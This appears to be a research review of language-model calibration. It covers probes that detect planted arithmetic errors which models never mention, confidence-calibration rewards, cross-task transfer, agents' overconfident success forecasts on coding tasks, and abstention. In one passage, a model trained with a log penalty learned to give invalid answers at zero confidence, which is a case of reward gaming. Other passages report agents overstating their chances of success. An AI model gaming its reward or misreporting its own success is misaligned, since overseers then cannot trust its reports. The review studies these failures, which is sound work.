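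In the open models, probes of hidden states ranked answers better than stated confidence did, by 0.10 on facts, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. Hidden states therefore contained some information that stated confidence did not reflect on all three kinds of question. In the same paper, predictors trained on hidden states from before the answer did not reliably carry over between facts, logic and mathematics.

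The most accurate of the 15 frontier models tested in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, July 2026) was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and stating their true chance of being right. The test used 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, looking up words, and things nobody could know.

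### An error the probe detects and the model doesn't mention

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested how a model responds when its earlier steps appear to contain a mistake. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and wrote out the earlier steps as if the model had already answered them. In 900 of the 1,400 resulting traces, one step is wrong. The error may be an off-by-one result, a value ten times too large, a wrong unit, addition instead of multiplication, or a wrong percentage. Later steps build on the wrong value, as they would in a real solution.

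One study tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In all five settings, a linear probe distinguished corrupted traces from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but the models' responses contained almost nothing about the errors. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 responses, although each got only 23% to 31% of even the clean problems right. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only the highest and lowest values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low ones.

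Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying, though part of the "knowing" may be superficial. A probe already reached about 0.91 using the average of all tokens' hidden states before any layer had run, so that score must come from which tokens appear in the text, such as an unusual unit or a very large number. A probe trained without off-by-one errors still detected them with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, which is better evidence because those errors look much like correct values.

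The same probe had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer. This test can't show a second failure of self-knowledge. The researchers trained the probe to detect whether an error was present, and every trace in this comparison contains one. They also defined a failure as a problem the model gets right without the error and wrong with it. The models got about 70% of the problems wrong even without the error, and those count as non-failures, so a probe that was good at predicting wrong answers could score badly.

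Goel and colleagues then used the probe as an alarm while the models worked. They give a full breakdown for one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on 65 corrupted traces:

| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several continuations and keep the one the probe rates least suspicious | 4 | 1 |

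According to the abstract, rechecking also fixed and broke answers, but the table shows no change. Redoing the step gave the larger net gain, five answers against three, but it made 16 right answers wrong. Sampling continuations fixed four answers and broke none on Llama 3.1 8B, though generation took roughly ten times as much compute. A control that picked a continuation at random would show how much of this gain comes from the probe.

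Redoing the step also reduced the share of corrupted traces that triggered an alarm from nearly all to about a third, but accuracy did not rise by a similar amount. One likely reason is that these models fail most of the problems even from a clean start, so their own errors remain after the planted one is removed.

With extended reasoning, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 29% to 13% on clean problems and from 28% to 1% on corrupted ones. But its responses averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so a length limit may have cut them off. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps a model notice errors.

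*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same gap without planted errors. Chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes on the same questions have AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the directions for actual correctness and stated confidence are at right angles in the hidden states. If so, a model can represent that an answer is doubtful without this affecting the confidence it states.

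### Training that rewards honest confidence

Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation, and the stated confidence doesn't matter. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence:

R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01.

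Under this reward, a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence avoids any penalty but earns a reward of zero.

Some penalties lack this property. In a toy task with very uncertain outcomes, Damani and colleagues replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, and the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence. It was therefore perfectly calibrated but never right. With the squared penalty, 34% of its answers were right and its calibration error was 0.02.

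On HotpotQA, whose questions require linking facts from several supplied passages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37. Training with the new reward cut this to 0.03 and left accuracy about the same, at 62% rather than 63%. It also made the model's confidence better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but this improvement was much smaller, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69.

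Ranking doesn't always improve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reward to Qwen3 8B on mathematics, which lowered calibration error but did not raise AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test set than on MATH problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

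They trace this to the model's habits before training. In three open models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 50%, even among wrong answers. A model trained by trial and error learns about a confidence value only when it states that value. For one answer, the push towards value i is

π_i (u_i − J)

where π_i is how often the model states that value, u_i is its expected reward and J is the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says 95% in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 30% in the other. The penalty averages 0.63 for saying 95% and 0.21 for saying 30%, so 30% is much better. But the push towards it is only about 0.0004, compared with 0.11 if the model said each value half the time.

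Wang and colleagues therefore show the model examples of low confidence first. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's target confidence is the average of its score and the question's success rate. If 40 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong solutions without learning to write those solutions. Across 16 benchmarks, this step improved calibration and ranking for all five training methods they tried.

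### Does the training carry over?

Damani and colleagues also tested their models on tasks they had not trained them on. The next table gives AUROCs for stated confidence, with calibration error in brackets. The last column is for a linear probe on the final layer of the model trained only for correctness. The probe was fitted to that model's results on the training task.

| Trained on → tested on | Before training | Correctness reward | Reward with calibration | Probe |
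|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → MATH | 0.59 (0.49) | 0.50 (0.61) | 0.72 (0.19) | 0.67 (0.15) |
| HotpotQA → GSM8K | 0.52 (0.22) | 0.50 (0.20) | 0.74 (0.20) | 0.53 (0.48) |
| Mathematics → TriviaQA | 0.51 (0.37) | 0.50 (0.43) | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.56 (0.23) |
| Mathematics → SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.50 (0.81) | 0.53 (0.84) | 0.52 (0.54) | 0.44 (0.66) |

This is the clearest evidence that honest confidence can carry over between tasks, in both directions. HotpotQA supplies passages and requires some reasoning, so this isn't quite a test of facts against reasoning. In all four rows, stated confidence after the new training had a higher AUROC than the probe. This may be because the model writes an analysis of its solution before giving a number and can adapt that analysis to the task, while a probe applies the same linear function to hidden states on every task. The final layer may also be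 a poor place to probe. The written analysis isn't essential to calibration, since omitting it raised the HotpotQA-trained model's average calibration error on new tasks only from 0.21 to 0.26, still well below the 0.46 after correctness training.

Some of the improvement in calibration may come simply from lower confidence overall. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the HotpotQA-trained model got 91% right but had a calibration error of 0.30. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.09 of that error, so the model must have been badly underconfident. On SimpleQA, it got 12% right and had an error of 0.34, probably from overconfidence. A model with middling confidence on every task would show this pattern. It would be much better calibrated than an overconfident model on hard tasks and worse calibrated on easy ones.

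A general level of confidence can't explain the AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.74 on mathematics, because it doesn't affect ranking. They could come from recognising hard problems, since each test pools many questions. On SimpleQA, the mathematics-trained model's AUROC stayed near chance until an extra round of worked examples raised it to 0.60.

Other teams also report that confidence training on mathematics carries over to facts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA. The model answered very few questions correctly, but its calibration rivalled that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reporting low confidence on every question would help calibration when nearly every answer is wrong, but the model compared even better with the larger models on measures that are less sensitive to accuracy.

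In *CALIBER* (2026), training on mathematics improved calibration on TriviaQA and on graduate-level science questions, although rival methods sometimes ranked answers slightly better. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate "companion" to estimate confidence on mathematics, and the companion's lead over other methods was larger on factual questions than on mathematics.

All three of these studies test transfer from mathematics to facts. Evidence on transfer from facts to reasoning, which matters most here, comes mainly from the HotpotQA experiment. Training on wrong derivations may also generalize more broadly than training on missing facts, just as the error probes transferred from logical inference to trivia but not from trivia to logical inference.

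### Forecasts on programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate whether their programs would work before writing them, using BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. They told the models in the prompt that a failure after a confident forecast would have very bad consequences. They also switched off hidden reasoning where models had it, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

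Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most could still rank tasks better than chance. How overconfident a model was did not match how well it ranked tasks, since most Claude models ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank better, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

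A second experiment tested whether experience helps. The model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. It could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar for a working program and losing a dollar for a faulty one. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would break even on average. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

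Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although it didn't get any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. For example, suppose a model rates 100 contracts and can complete 33 of the 50 it rates highest. If it accepts all 100, it earns nothing. If it accepts only those 50, it earns 33 − 17 = 16 dollars with the same ranking. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit.

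All the models chose roughly rationally given their stated probabilities. Each was somewhat averse to risk, accepting contracts when its confidence was above some level and declining them when it was below. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect whatever guides the models' decisions, and they decided poorly because their estimates were too high.

The experiment can't show whether a model knows its own particular strengths. To give every model the same contracts, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that the original models either all solved or all failed. A model could therefore choose perfectly just by knowing which tasks are hard for models in general. Moran and Whiting found that models largely share this kind of knowledge when they judge what they can solve.

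### Updating during a task

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. One would expect these estimates to improve as the model read the code and tried fixes.

Most models' confidence estimates did not improve as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Final estimates ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better than first estimates in four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. The Sonnet models' ranking improved early on because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. Their ranking later became worse than it was at the start, as their confidence slowly rose on the failing tasks too. Reasoning models did no better than the others,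 and sometimes did worse.

This slow rise in confidence is a problem for anyone who wants to stop bad runs. An agent's confidence may rise simply because it has edited more files and run more commands, whether or not the work is any good.

### Predicting 77% and achieving 22%

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and examined estimates made before, during and after each run. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. For each run, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the run, the estimating model could read the code but not change or execute anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, with instructions either to judge whether it was correct or to look for bugs.

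| Model (actual success rate) | Before: mean estimate, AUROC | Review after: mean estimate, AUROC | Search for bugs: mean estimate, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

In the best-known result, Gemini's review predicted 77% success when the actual rate was 22%. That 55-point gap is a failure of calibration, but it doesn't show whether the estimates could distinguish successes from failures. If Gemini had given every run 77%, its AUROC would have been 0.5. If it had given 90% to every success and about 73% to every failure, the average would still have been 77%, but the AUROC would have been 1.0. An operator could then have accepted only the runs rated above 80% and made no mistakes. The actual AUROC was 0.51, so Gemini's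 estimates were almost useless for picking out failures.

Estimates made before the run had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews for all three models, even though the reviewer could see the finished work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on a detail it couldn't look up. After seeing a neat implementation, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed. But with only 100 tasks, none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant. The interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

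Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates and gave the best calibration for every model. In one example, the ordinary reviewer gave a small addition that looked right an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that later code would drop the new field from the output and gave it a 25% chance. The change failed.

For GPT, however, the new instructions lowered estimates by about the same amount on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), so they added no information. Applying a standard statistical rescaling to the estimates from ordinary reviews reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when it searched for bugs, without changing how well the estimates ranked runs. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which would be an improvement in ranking, but the samples are too small to confirm it.

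Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but about as much in successful runs as in failing ones. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, so it ended up underconfident. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet. The prompts may explain the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues asked for signs of confusion in the work so far, while Barkan and colleagues asked only for the chance of success. If an instruction can reverse the trend, neither trend shows much about what the model has detected about its progress.

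These AUROCs are low even though they pool different tasks. On another set of bug-fixing tasks, Shi and Assunção reached 0.92 just by counting how many other models failed each task. The agents' stated confidence therefore seems to miss much of the difference in difficulty between tasks, as well as any difference between runs.

The models in these agent studies date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may be better at predicting their own success. A smaller gap between predicted and actual success rates would not be enough to show this. If a model always predicts 77%, the gap will shrink as its success rate rises towards 77%, even though the model is no better at predicting which runs will fail. Tests of newer agents should therefore report AUROC as well as the gap, preferably from repeated runs of the same task.

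### Abstaining on facts and on reasoning

A model that declines questions about unknown people may still attempt problems it will get wrong. Its refusals on factual questions depend partly on recognising names, which a word problem may not require. Even among factual questions, Llama's training to refuse carried over poorly to questions about familiar subjects that it answered wrongly.

Models' default behavior on reasoning tasks is consistent with this. The small models in the arithmetic study failed most problems and never hedged, and the coding models overestimated their chances of success, so they accepted contracts they should have declined. Training for reasoning may make the problem worse. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), which found that models struggle to abstain when they should, and often more so after such training.

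One remedy is to reward abstention directly. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. This teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but not by how much. When they made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its average AUROC on new tasks was 0.59, compared with 0.68 for the model trained with the calibration reward. They did not measure whether the abstentions carried over to new tasks.

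A system can also use stated confidence to decide when to abstain, by withholding every answer below a chosen level. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* does this on hard competition mathematics. If stated confidence carries over to a new task, abstention does too, but confidence that is generally too high or too low will make the system abstain too rarely or too often. At a threshold of 50%, the underconfident model on CommonsenseQA might withhold many right answers, while Gemini's reviews would let most failed changes through.

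On this evidence, abstaining on unknown facts does not by itself lead a model to abstain on reasoning it will get wrong, though training can bring the two behaviours closer together. To test this directly, researchers could give one model factual questions and mathematics problems that it fails equally often, with the same reward for saying "I don't know". They would train it to abstain on the facts alone, then count how many wrong and how many right mathematical answers it withholds. The behaviour has carried over if the model withholds wrong answers at a much higher rate than right ones. Equal rates would mean that it has only become more cautious.
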